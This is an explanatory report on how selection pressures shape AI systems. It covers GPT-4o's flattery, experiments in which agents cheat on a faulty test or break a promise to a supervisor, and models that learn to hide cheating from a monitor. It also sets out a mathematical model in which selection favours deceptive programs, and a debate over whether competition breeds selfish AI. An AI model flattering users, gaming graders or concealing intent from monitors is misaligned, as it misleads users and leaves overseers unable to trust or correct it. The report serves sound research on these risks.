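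On one reading of these events, the laboratories' designers act deliberately, but competition prevents them from slowing down. Each company may prefer a slower race but expect a rival to take its place if it slows alone. Kavukcuoglu calls being at the frontier "priority zero". After Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made the same argument about countries, saying that the United States must not slow AI development with excessive regulation. Competition was also central to Hendrycks's 2023 warning about selection among AI systems.

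The other reading is that the industry moves fast because the people in it choose to, and that talk of an unstoppable race is partly an excuse. Only a few companies can afford to work at the frontier, and their leaders know one another and can change priorities when they want to. For example, OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Governments can also intervene, as the June order taking a leading model off the market shows.

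The evidence from 2026 fits the first reading better, though it doesn't show that stopping is impossible. Every known pause was brief, and no company stayed behind for long in order to be safe. The leaders' requests for common limits suggest that they don't think they can slow down alone, although they might also want limits to hold back their challengers. Nobody planned the industry's pace, so it lacks a designer in that sense, but this may only be because nobody has made a binding agreement yet.

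Open-weight developers would make such an agreement harder to keep. If every closed-model company stopped today and Moonshot AI kept up its recent pace, it would catch up in about three months. After that it would have no stronger model to learn from, so it might slow down. How much it slowed would depend on how much of its progress had come from copying. The American official and the people familiar with Chinese developers disagree about how much did.

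## GPT-4o's flattery and agents that copy cheating

AI companies compete to have their models chosen, but people do not always choose the better answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered and agreed with users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them "rather than actually improving the responses". A sycophantic answer can therefore have high fitness and low quality, like an axe that people copy for its looks.

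### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, a chatbot that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains fairly candidly what went wrong. The new version of GPT-4o not only praised people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is selection among responses by criteria that people set, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

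A small change in weighting can be enough to make training reinforce flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.6. If the total is the main score plus k times the user score, the flattering answer has the higher total once k exceeds 0.5. Crossing that threshold would change which answer training reinforces, even if the answers and the users' tastes stayed the same.

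We can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because OpenAI called its assessment early and the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, says more simply that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

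The flattery then survived another round of selection, in which people decided whether to release the model. The results of automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The company later called this the wrong decision.

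OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What customers selected

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had grown attached to the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It also made GPT-5 friendlier in response to complaints that it was too formal. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

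This was selection by customers rather than selection in training. In training, ratings from many people change which answers a model tends to give, and no single user decides the result. Customers choose between whole models, so someone who picks a model for its warmth also gets its mistakes. Their choices affect later models only if developers respond to them, as OpenAI did when it adjusted GPT-5.

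The trial before the April release is better evidence that users like flattery than the August protests are, because users in the trial seemed to like a model that turned out to be sycophantic. The model that came back after the protests was not the April version, and people could miss GPT-4o's style without wanting it to agree with everything they said. The protesters may also have been a small minority, although the 0.1% figure understates the demand, since most users had no access to the model by then.

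Like OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude is sometimes sycophantic. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to figures the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. The exact rates are uncertain because Anthropic used an automatic classifier to identify sycophancy.

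### Traits that hitchhike on a correct reward

Rewarding only correct answers would not necessarily prevent all this, because a trait can spread in training even if the reward never refers to it. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, training selects a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes its selection. How common the pattern was to begin with also matters.

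*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the Price equation describes this process. The items are possible prompt-response pairs, and a pair's relative fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait visible in the response, such as agreeing with the user, the transmission term is zero, because a sycophantic response stays sycophantic however the model changes. The selection term therefore accounts for the whole change in the trait.

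They tested this on a small language model answering multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Prompts included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 training steps, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Models whose hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time ignored them, as did models trained without hints. The Price equation accounted for the change to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the hint always determines the answer.

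A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can't do the sums, follows the hint in 20% of its answers and otherwise guesses among four options. If the hints are right half the time, so are the answers that follow them, compared with 25% of the guesses. If a training step doubles the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones, the share of answers that follow the hint becomes:

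(0.2 × 1.5) / (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.25) ≈ 23%

After twenty such steps, the share would be about 91%. If the hints were right only 25% of the time, following them would be no better than guessing, so the share would not grow.

In this experiment, following the hint helped the model earn its reward, and became a fault only when the hints were wrong. Soubki and colleagues also simulated a trait that had no effect on reward but happened to be more common among good answers, and that trait spread too. They compare this result to an experiment in which Soviet geneticists bred foxes only for tameness and also got floppy ears and curled tails.

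The equation only accounts for changes after they happen, so developers can't use it to predict which traits will hitchhike. They have to think of a trait before they can measure it, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy.

### Learning to please the grader

A model might also learn to aim at the reward itself. The "grader" is the automated process that scores a model's work in training. A model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to do what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader:

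1. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos.
2. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse.
3. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If each tended to write in the style that it believed the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader.

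The method needs two opposing preferences because a model given only the grader's preference might infer that users share it. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison, but for the model trained to please users, it often failed when it compared users' preferences with the grader's.

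They then applied it to four stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training, so these were not the models OpenAI released. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Preferences between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four task sets they examined most closely, and results were mixed on the other two.

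Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| What the model had learned | Early stage broke its promise | Late stage broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
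| The grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late model was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested it only under that condition might have concluded that training had improved its character. It already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the invented documents, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat.

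This result comes from one training run and may not hold for others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after similar training. The effect did not appear. The difference might come from the amount of training or the kind of tasks, but nobody has yet shown which.

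*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training with the same computing power will favour strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 rounds of training. If these are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, about 100 rounds can reinforce a habit specific to one kind. With 100 kinds of task, only about 10 can. In both cases, all 1,000 rounds can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards.

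*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a simpler mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. If this is right, it is awkward for developers, because varying the tasks is the usual way to stop a model from learning a narrow trick. Developers could still counteract the tendency with other training, and the failed replication suggests that it is not inevitable.

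### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Traits can also spread between AI systems after training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each session and round separately. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so any correct program would fail it. Their instructions were not to get round the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the answer needed to pass.

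Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams. Each team had a shared file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round, with code that passed the visible tests labelled as accepted. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid found that this higher rate was mostly due to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

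GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra also cheated more often when the file contained an accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so putting language models in teams does not inevitably lead to this behaviour.

Fewer agents cheated when they saw that an earlier cheat had been rejected, but many still did. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. When a note in the file said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents cheated, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.

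Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the work was labelled. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But no agents cheated on their second problem.

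In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect disappeared.

### Contagion and selection

Imitation can spread a trait that gives nobody an advantage. An accent may become common because people pick it up from their neighbours, even if it doesn't benefit them. This is contagion, and it becomes selection only if people copy some accents more than others because of how the accents sound.

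Cheating spread through the networks by contagion, without selection among the agents. The agents all ran on the same model, and nobody made extra copies of the cheaters or deleted the honest ones. If each agent counts as leaving one copy of itself in the next round, they all have the same fitness. The Price equation's selection term is then zero, and the transmission term accounts for the entire rise from 11% to 30%.

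The methods that agents used are a less clear case. Cheating had an advantage because it passed a test that honest code failed, and agents could run the test themselves. They were also more likely to copy a cheat labelled "accepted" than the same cheat labelled "rejected", which looks like selection among methods. To isolate contagion, an experimenter would need a forbidden method that works no better than the permitted one.

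Selection would also act on cheating among agents if their operators copied the highest scorers or trained the next model on accepted work. A trait that began to spread by imitation could then become part of later models. Vaid leaves open whether this would produce lasting misbehaviour. Training on accepted work would be a natural mistake, because such work looks like good training material.

### Can designers simply reverse it?

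Developers can sometimes counter selection, even for a trait users like. OpenAI's staff noticed GPT-4o's flattery and removed it within about five days of starting the release. They did this by going back to the previous version, which was itself artificial selection. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after poor results in alignment tests.

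But flattery is unusually easy to spot, since every user can read it. The late o3 model would have looked honest in any test it interpreted as rewarding honesty. Testers could likewise miss any trait that appears only when the grader rewards something the developers don't want. Researchers found the Darwin Gödel Machine's fake perfect score by inspecting the agent's code, which is harder to do for millions of agents in use.

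Training against a fault can also select for hiding it. Vaid cites an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but stopped revealing their intent. Restoring an old version avoids this problem only if that version doesn't already have the fault.

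Reversing one update also doesn't change what customers like. If people still prefer an agreeable model, a company that makes its model franker may lose some customers to a rival. The August protests suggest that this pressure is real, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway, which suggests that a company can resist it, at least when few customers still use the model.

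## A mathematical model of AIs that design their successors

OpenAI's staff could undo GPT-4o's flattery because they decided which version came next. In an April 2026 paper, Kenneth Harris considers AI programs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each program gets. In this breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control the copying, but the AI systems supply the variation. Harris asks whether fitness must rise in this population, and whether people would benefit if it did.

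### Why fitness does not have to rise

The Price equation works for any measurable trait, including fitness itself. If every copy is exact, the transmission term is zero and the equation becomes:

change in mean fitness = variance of fitness / mean fitness

Variance is never negative, so mean fitness can't fall, and it keeps rising as long as some items are fitter than others. This is a version of the theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. For example, if half of a set of axes leave one copy each and half leave three, mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so mean fitness rises by 0.5, to 2.5.

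Mutation brings back the transmission term, which is usually negative because most random changes do harm. The fittest type may then lose. Biologists often picture designs as points on a landscape whose height is fitness. On a narrow peak, a small mutation causes a steep drop, while on a broad peak it costs little. Harris calculates how fast a population settled around one peak grows in each generation:

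growth = f₀ × [s² / (s² + c)]^(d/2), where c = [σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²s²)] / 2

Here f₀ is the height of the peak, s is its width, σ is the typical size of a mutation and d is the number of traits that can mutate. The table compares two peaks when d is 2.

| Mutations | Narrow peak (f₀ = 3, s² = 2) | Broad peak (f₀ = 2, s² = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Small (σ² = 0.1) | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Large (σ² = 1) | 1.5 | 1.6 |

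When mutations are large, the population on the broad peak takes over, even though the fittest design is on the narrow peak. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest".

This happens in real viruses. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, compared two populations of the vesicular stomatitis virus. One replicated faster, but a harmful mutation reduced its fitness about seven times as much on average. The faster population won under ordinary conditions and lost when the researchers added enough of a drug that causes mutations. Something similar happened in a population of neural networks that copied themselves with frequent errors. Lethal mutations became rarer over time, according to *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*.

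### An endless tree of programs

A biological population can hover around a peak because some mutants change back. When an AI system redesigns its successor, its descendants may never return to the old design. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with an endless tree that grows from a single program. Each program has fixed probabilities of proposing particular successors. A program's fitness is the factor by which people multiply its resources when they pass them on to its successors. If program n proposes program m with probability Q, then:

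amount of m in the next generation = amount of n × fitness of n × Q

If a program has fitness 3 and proposes a certain successor 20% of the time, 10 units of it will produce 6 units of that successor. Even an exact copy gets a new place in the tree, so nothing moves backwards in the tree.

In the simplest tree, every program has only one possible successor. Suppose each successor is half as fit as its parent, so fitness goes 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... Mean fitness then approaches zero. People still apply the same standard in every generation, but they have only one kind of program to judge, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the entire decline.

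Letting people choose between programs doesn't necessarily increase fitness. Suppose the original program starts two lines of descent, one losing 10% of its fitness in each generation and the other losing 50%. People shift resources towards the better line every time, but mean fitness still approaches zero because selection can only favour the best programs available.

A capable AI could keep designing worse successors, because people might reward a program for answering questions well, and such a program may not be good at designing other programs. Many of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents, for example, could no longer edit code, although each had a working parent.

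### Why a program's own fitness can mislead

A fit program can have unfit descendants. To predict which programs matter in the long run, Harris measures the growth of a program's whole lineage, meaning the program and its descendants. The lineage exponent is the lineage's long-run average growth factor per generation. If a lineage starts with one unit of the program and has Z units in total after s generations, its exponent is the value that Z^(1/s) approaches as s increases. For example, a lineage that alternately stays the same size and doubles has an exponent of √2, or about 1.41.

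In some lineages, average growth never settles on a single value. If a lineage alternates between spells of no growth and spells of doubling, and each spell is vastly longer than all the earlier ones combined, its average keeps swinging between 1 and 2. For such lineages, Harris uses the upper and lower limits of the average.

A small difference between two lineages' exponents eventually makes one lineage much larger than the other. If they start at the same size and grow by factors of 1.5 and 1.4 per generation, the second will be about a thousandth of the size of the first after 100 generations. A program's exponent can't be higher than its parent's, because all of the program's descendants also belong to the parent's lineage. Exponents can therefore only stay the same or fall along a line of descent, and any branch whose exponent drops below the original program's will shrink to a negligible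 share, provided the exponents all exist.

Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two possible successors, one better and one worse, and proposes each half the time. The original program has fitness 1. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/8 and so on. In this tree a program's lineage exponent is the highest fitness that its descendants can approach. After two steps there are four programs:

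| Steps so far | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Worse, worse | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Worse, better | 0.75 | 1 |
| Better, worse | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Better, better | 1.75 | 2 |

The program that got better and then worse has fitness 1.25, exactly the population average at this point. But its descendants can never get past 1.5, because all later steps together can add only 1/4. The descendants of the best program can approach 2, so they eventually crowd out those of the program that got worse. The same happens at every later step. In the long run, only programs that have improved at every step have descendants that make up more than a negligible share of the population.

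This tree is unusual in that the steps keep shrinking and no lineage can make up for a mistake. If a late breakthrough could be larger than an early loss, a program that looked mediocre might have the best lineage.

Something like this happens in practice. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested how well different measures predicted the best score that a coding agent's descendants would reach. Measures based on the agent's own score had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with that best score. They also tested the share of tests passed by the agent and all its descendants so far, excluding the results most closely tied to the score being predicted. This measure had correlations of 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on another.

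Choosing parents by this measure produced an agent that solved 56.7% of 60 software problems, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference is only two problems, so it could easily be luck. This method also used much less computing time, 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231, though part of that reduction came from running tasks in parallel more efficiently. The measure only roughly corresponds to the lineage exponent, which depends on infinitely many generations.

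A program's own fitness is still informative about its long-term success. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* reports that short-term fitness "largely but not entirely" predicts which strains win in the long run.

### Two ways of holding on to gains

Since fitness can fall, Harris looks for conditions that prevent it. One candidate is that every program has a chance of at least η of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself. A program could meet this condition by sometimes proposing itself. Under this condition, if the highest fitness anywhere in the tree is f*, the population's average growth factor will eventually be at least η × f*.

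This is a weak guarantee. If η is 10%, average growth could be only a tenth of what the best programs achieve. Mean fitness doesn't have to settle down either, as a version of one of Harris's examples shows:

- The best program has fitness 1. Half of its successors are just as good.
- Its other successors have fitness 0 in one generation and 0.5 in the next, alternating for ever.
- Programs with fitness 0.5 produce equally fit successors half the time and useless ones otherwise.

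Every program has a 50% chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, yet mean fitness ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.625 and never gets near 1. Selection removes the useless programs in each generation, but the good programs keep producing more useless ones.

Harris's stronger condition, η-locking, solves the problem. Every program must have at least a chance η of proposing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. If fitness has an upper limit, the population then concentrates at the highest reachable fitness.

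The proof is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 10 and η is 10%. Choose a level just below the maximum, such as 9.5, and compare how fast different programs multiply:

- Some program in the tree must have a fitness above 9.5, say 9.6. Its locked copies multiply by 9.6 in every generation and never turn into anything worse.
- Programs with a fitness of 9.5 or less multiply by 9.5 at most.
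- Unlocked programs above 9.5 multiply by up to 10, but at least a tenth of their successors are locked copies. Their unlocked successors therefore multiply by 9 at most.

The locked programs above 9.5 outgrow everything else and take over. The same argument works for 9.9, 9.99 or any other level below 10.

In *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, Rudolph had proved a similar result for a standard kind of simulated evolution. The standard version never settles on the best solution, but versions that always keep the best solution found so far do.

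In Harris's theorem, "highest reachable" means the best program that this particular tree contains, so locking can't produce a better design if no chain of successors leads to it. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the process takes. If a locked program starts as a millionth of the population and is 1% fitter than everything else, it needs about 1,400 generations to make up half of the population, whereas the main Darwin Gödel Machine experiment ran for 80 rounds.

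The result fails if fitness has no upper limit. Suppose that in each generation a new program is so fit that its successors vastly outnumber everything that came before. If 10% of these successors are locked copies, a tiny fraction are even better programs and the rest are useless, then nearly 90% of the population is useless at any time, even though mean fitness grows without limit. Harris doesn't know whether mean fitness can also keep falling back to low levels in such cases. A test score that stops at 100% has an upper limit, but the limit would be harder to identify if people allocated computing power according to profit.

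### Locking and the copying of tools

Locking is an extreme form of the faithful copying that a ratchet needs. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already relied on learning from others needed copying fidelity above about 85% before cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions. Populations that mostly learned alone needed nearly 100%.

Harris's condition is looser in one respect, because it would be met even if only 1% of successors were locked copies and the other 99% were failures. But those copies have to be perfect and stay perfect for ever, and no hand-axe maker could copy that accurately.

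AI developers can impose locking from outside by saving a model's weights, so they don't have to rely on the model to propose itself. But a locked line in Harris's sense must keep running and receiving resources in proportion to its fitness, so an old model that a company stores without running is only a backup. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive falls in between, because it keeps old agents as possible parents but doesn't make more copies of them.

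Harris also assumes that a program's fitness never changes, but a model that people value this year may be obsolete next year. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models lineages of AI copies when what people reward varies from one generation to the next. All the copies in a generation face the same conditions, so if they all take the unrewarded action, the lineage dies out. Suppose people reward one action 70% of the time and another the other 30%. A lineage whose copies always take the more popular action has less than a 3% chance of lasting ten generations, while a lineage whose copies are split between the two actions always has some survivors. A population of identical locked copies could therefore be fragile when conditions change.

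### When higher fitness is good for people

Harris treats a program's benefit to people as separate from its fitness. Two programs that receive the same resources may do different amounts of good, so the model uses the average benefit at each level of fitness. The population's expected benefit approaches the average benefit at the highest reachable fitness if average benefit is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, fitness has a limit, and locking holds.

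The population converges on very helpful programs if the most helpful programs are also the fittest, but it converges just as reliably on programs that keep users hooked if people give those the most computing power.

The result also depends on harm being limited. Harris models a program whose catastrophic harm no benefit could make up for by making benefit the logarithm of fitness, which is minus infinity when fitness is zero. If even a tiny share of programs have zero fitness, the expected benefit is then minus infinity, even if the rest are excellent.

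The problem doesn't depend on the extreme assumption of an infinite loss. The theorem describes where the population ends up, but a disaster on the way there may be irreversible. If each generation has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one in 1,000 generations is about 63%. Locking reduces the danger only if the share of dangerous programs shrinks quickly enough. It may not shrink at all if dangerous programs are fit, which is possible when people can't recognise them.

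### Why selection can favour deception

Harris next supposes that people judge programs partly by how useful they seem. A program then has two characteristics, its capability and its way of deceiving evaluators, and its fitness is the sum of what each contributes:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

The two characteristics evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With locking and a limit on fitness, the population's fitness approaches the highest reachable total. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, that total is 12, which a program can reach only with the maximum of both. The population therefore ends up as capable and as deceptive as possible.

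A smaller reward for deception changes only how long the population takes to reach the same end state. Locking makes the problem worse because it preserves a successful trick as reliably as a real improvement.

In this model, a trait counts as deception if it makes evaluators rate a program above its real capability, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. GPT-4o's flattery would qualify. The philosopher Boudry disputes the premise in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that a language model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone once it is in use.

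The assumption that the two contributions add up is convenient but probably wrong. It implies that deception never gets in the way of capability. If a program had to divide its effort between them, selection might favour a less capable program. For example, one with 9 points from capability and 3 from deception would beat one with 10 and 1. Evaluators might also punish the deception they catch, so a clumsy deceiver could do worse than an honest program. Selection would then favour either honesty or better deception, depending on which was easier to reach.

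### Would objective tests help?

Harris suggests allocating resources by automated tests, such as benchmarks, instead of human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing from deceiving human evaluators. Harris acknowledges that programs could still game the tests, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did, and concludes only that automated tests may reduce selection for deceiving people in particular.

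This cautious version is reasonable, but the benefit could be small, partly because unwanted traits can spread along with rewarded ones even when the reward is correct, as in the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues. Harris rules this out in the model by assuming that deception and capability evolve independently. If the most capable programs also tended to be the best at misleading people, selecting for capability alone would make deception more common.

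A program that learns to game a test may also misbehave outside it. Højmark and colleagues suggest that working out what a grader rewards is a reliable way to get a high reward "under almost any reward function". A program that evolved to do this with automated graders might do the same with human graders later. Soubki and colleagues cite research in which models that learned to game their rewards went on to misbehave more widely.

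Developers could add a penalty for the unwanted trait, as Soubki and colleagues propose:

reward = task score − λ × amount of the trait

If a deceptive answer gains one extra point on the task, a penalty of more than one point makes it score lower than an honest answer. But the penalty works only for deception that developers can measure, and it could favour programs that hide their deception better.

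*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict which behaviours reinforcement learning would encourage in a language model, using an equation borrowed from population genetics. Before training began, the developers measured the share of responses that showed a behaviour, π, and how much better than average those responses scored, Ā. In each round of training, the behaviour gains weight in proportion to π × Ā, so a behaviour in 10% of responses with an advantage of 0.5 gets the same initial push as one in 50% of responses with an advantage of 0.1. The predictions were more accurate than those based only on how common a behaviour was at the start, and they correctly showed that changing the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

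Unlike the Price equation, this method makes predictions. But it would miss any behaviour that was too rare to show up in the initial sample or that nobody had thought to measure.

Objective tests are least useful for measuring qualities such as honesty about questions that nobody can yet answer. People also have to choose the tests and decide whether to trust the results, so a program could still benefit from making a good impression on them.

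### What the model leaves out

Harris calls the model extremely simplified and lists many omissions. Its AI systems don't communicate, compete strategically or form coalitions. Each program inherits everything from a single parent, whereas Vaid's agents picked up cheating from teammates. If running systems can learn from one another, even a locked program might start to behave differently unless its operators also isolate it.

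The tree also has no way to combine two designs. In the example with better and worse steps, a good idea in a declining lineage almost disappears over time. Real developers can copy it into a stronger program, and some software already does this. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, a system that combines agents from different branches. Combining designs could make progress faster than in Harris's model, but it would also make unwanted traits harder to eliminate by cutting off a branch.

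Harris's programs also cannot change how they design successors in response to their circumstances. In *Hyperagents* (2026), by contrast, the agent that proposes changes has access to the entire archive of earlier agents and their scores. It could detect that a line of descent was getting worse and return to an earlier design, which would avoid the slow decline in the single-line example without any locking.

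The model also treats the population as infinitely divisible, so a program that makes up a millionth of it keeps growing if it is fitter than the rest. In a real population of a few hundred agents, the smallest possible share is one agent, and a promising program can disappear by chance before selection has much effect.

Finally, the model assumes that people never change their criteria. In practice, they can do so when they notice a problem, as OpenAI promised to do after GPT-4o, and this could stop deception from reaching its maximum. But AI systems may come to influence the criteria too. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* also describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which an AI reviewer helps assess coding agents and evolves along with them.

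## The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI: who controls reproduction

Harris's model assumes that people decide which AI programs get more computing power. A dispute over whether they can keep that control reached *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in 2026. Everyone involved accepts that AI systems can evolve, but they disagree about whether people control this evolution the way they control dog breeding, and about how close people are to losing that control.

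### Would competition favour selfish AI?

The dispute goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If so, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

A system is selfish in this sense if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others. It need not intend to do so, just as a cuckoo doesn't when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest. The definition is so broad that Hendrycks counts an AI that takes over somebody's job, even if its owner bought it to do that job.

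According to Hendrycks, AI systems easily meet Lewontin's three conditions. They will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. They will resemble their predecessors because even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Some will spread more than others because they are more accurate, cheaper or harder to switch off.

To see why selfish systems might win, suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the options of the first plus some illegal ones, so it will tend to outperform the first. But the size of this advantage depends on the law. If an illegal shortcut earns G and carries a probability p of a fine F, it pays on average only when:

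G > p × F

A shortcut that gains $1 million and risks a $5 million fine is profitable if the chance of a fine is 10%, but not if it is 30%. Competition therefore favours lawbreakers only where enforcement is weak. Hendrycks proposes regulation, better training objectives and checks on what happens inside AI systems, but expects every safeguard to have gaps.

Natural selection often produces cooperation among animals, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons for cooperation would protect people from AIs. AIs would have reason to return favours only while people had something to offer. Helping relatives spreads when r × b > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Two copies of one model would have an r of about 1, while r between an AI and a person would be close to zero, so AIs would tend to favour each other. Once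 people no longer contributed anything, a group of AIs and people would also lose to a group of AIs alone.

People still choose which AI systems to build and sell, which looks like artificial selection. Hendrycks thinks the distinction between artificial and natural selection hardly matters in practice, because a company that has to keep up with its rivals will choose the most competitive system, whatever its managers would prefer. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development already counts as natural selection. Most of the later dispute is about whether competitive pressure justifies that conclusion.

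### AI as a domesticated species

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025. They start from Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Bacteria evolving in a pond are a clear case of natural selection. Most computer viruses are a marginal one, because they copy themselves but hardly vary. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that AI development is far from the clear cases:

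| Dimension | Clear case of natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including rivals' |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

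They consider the last difference the most important. Wolves and poodles both meet Lewontin's conditions, but they turned out very differently because people decide which poodles breed. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between a broad and a narrow meaning of "natural selection". AI evolves in the broad sense, but the prediction that it will become selfish is plausible only in the narrow sense, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

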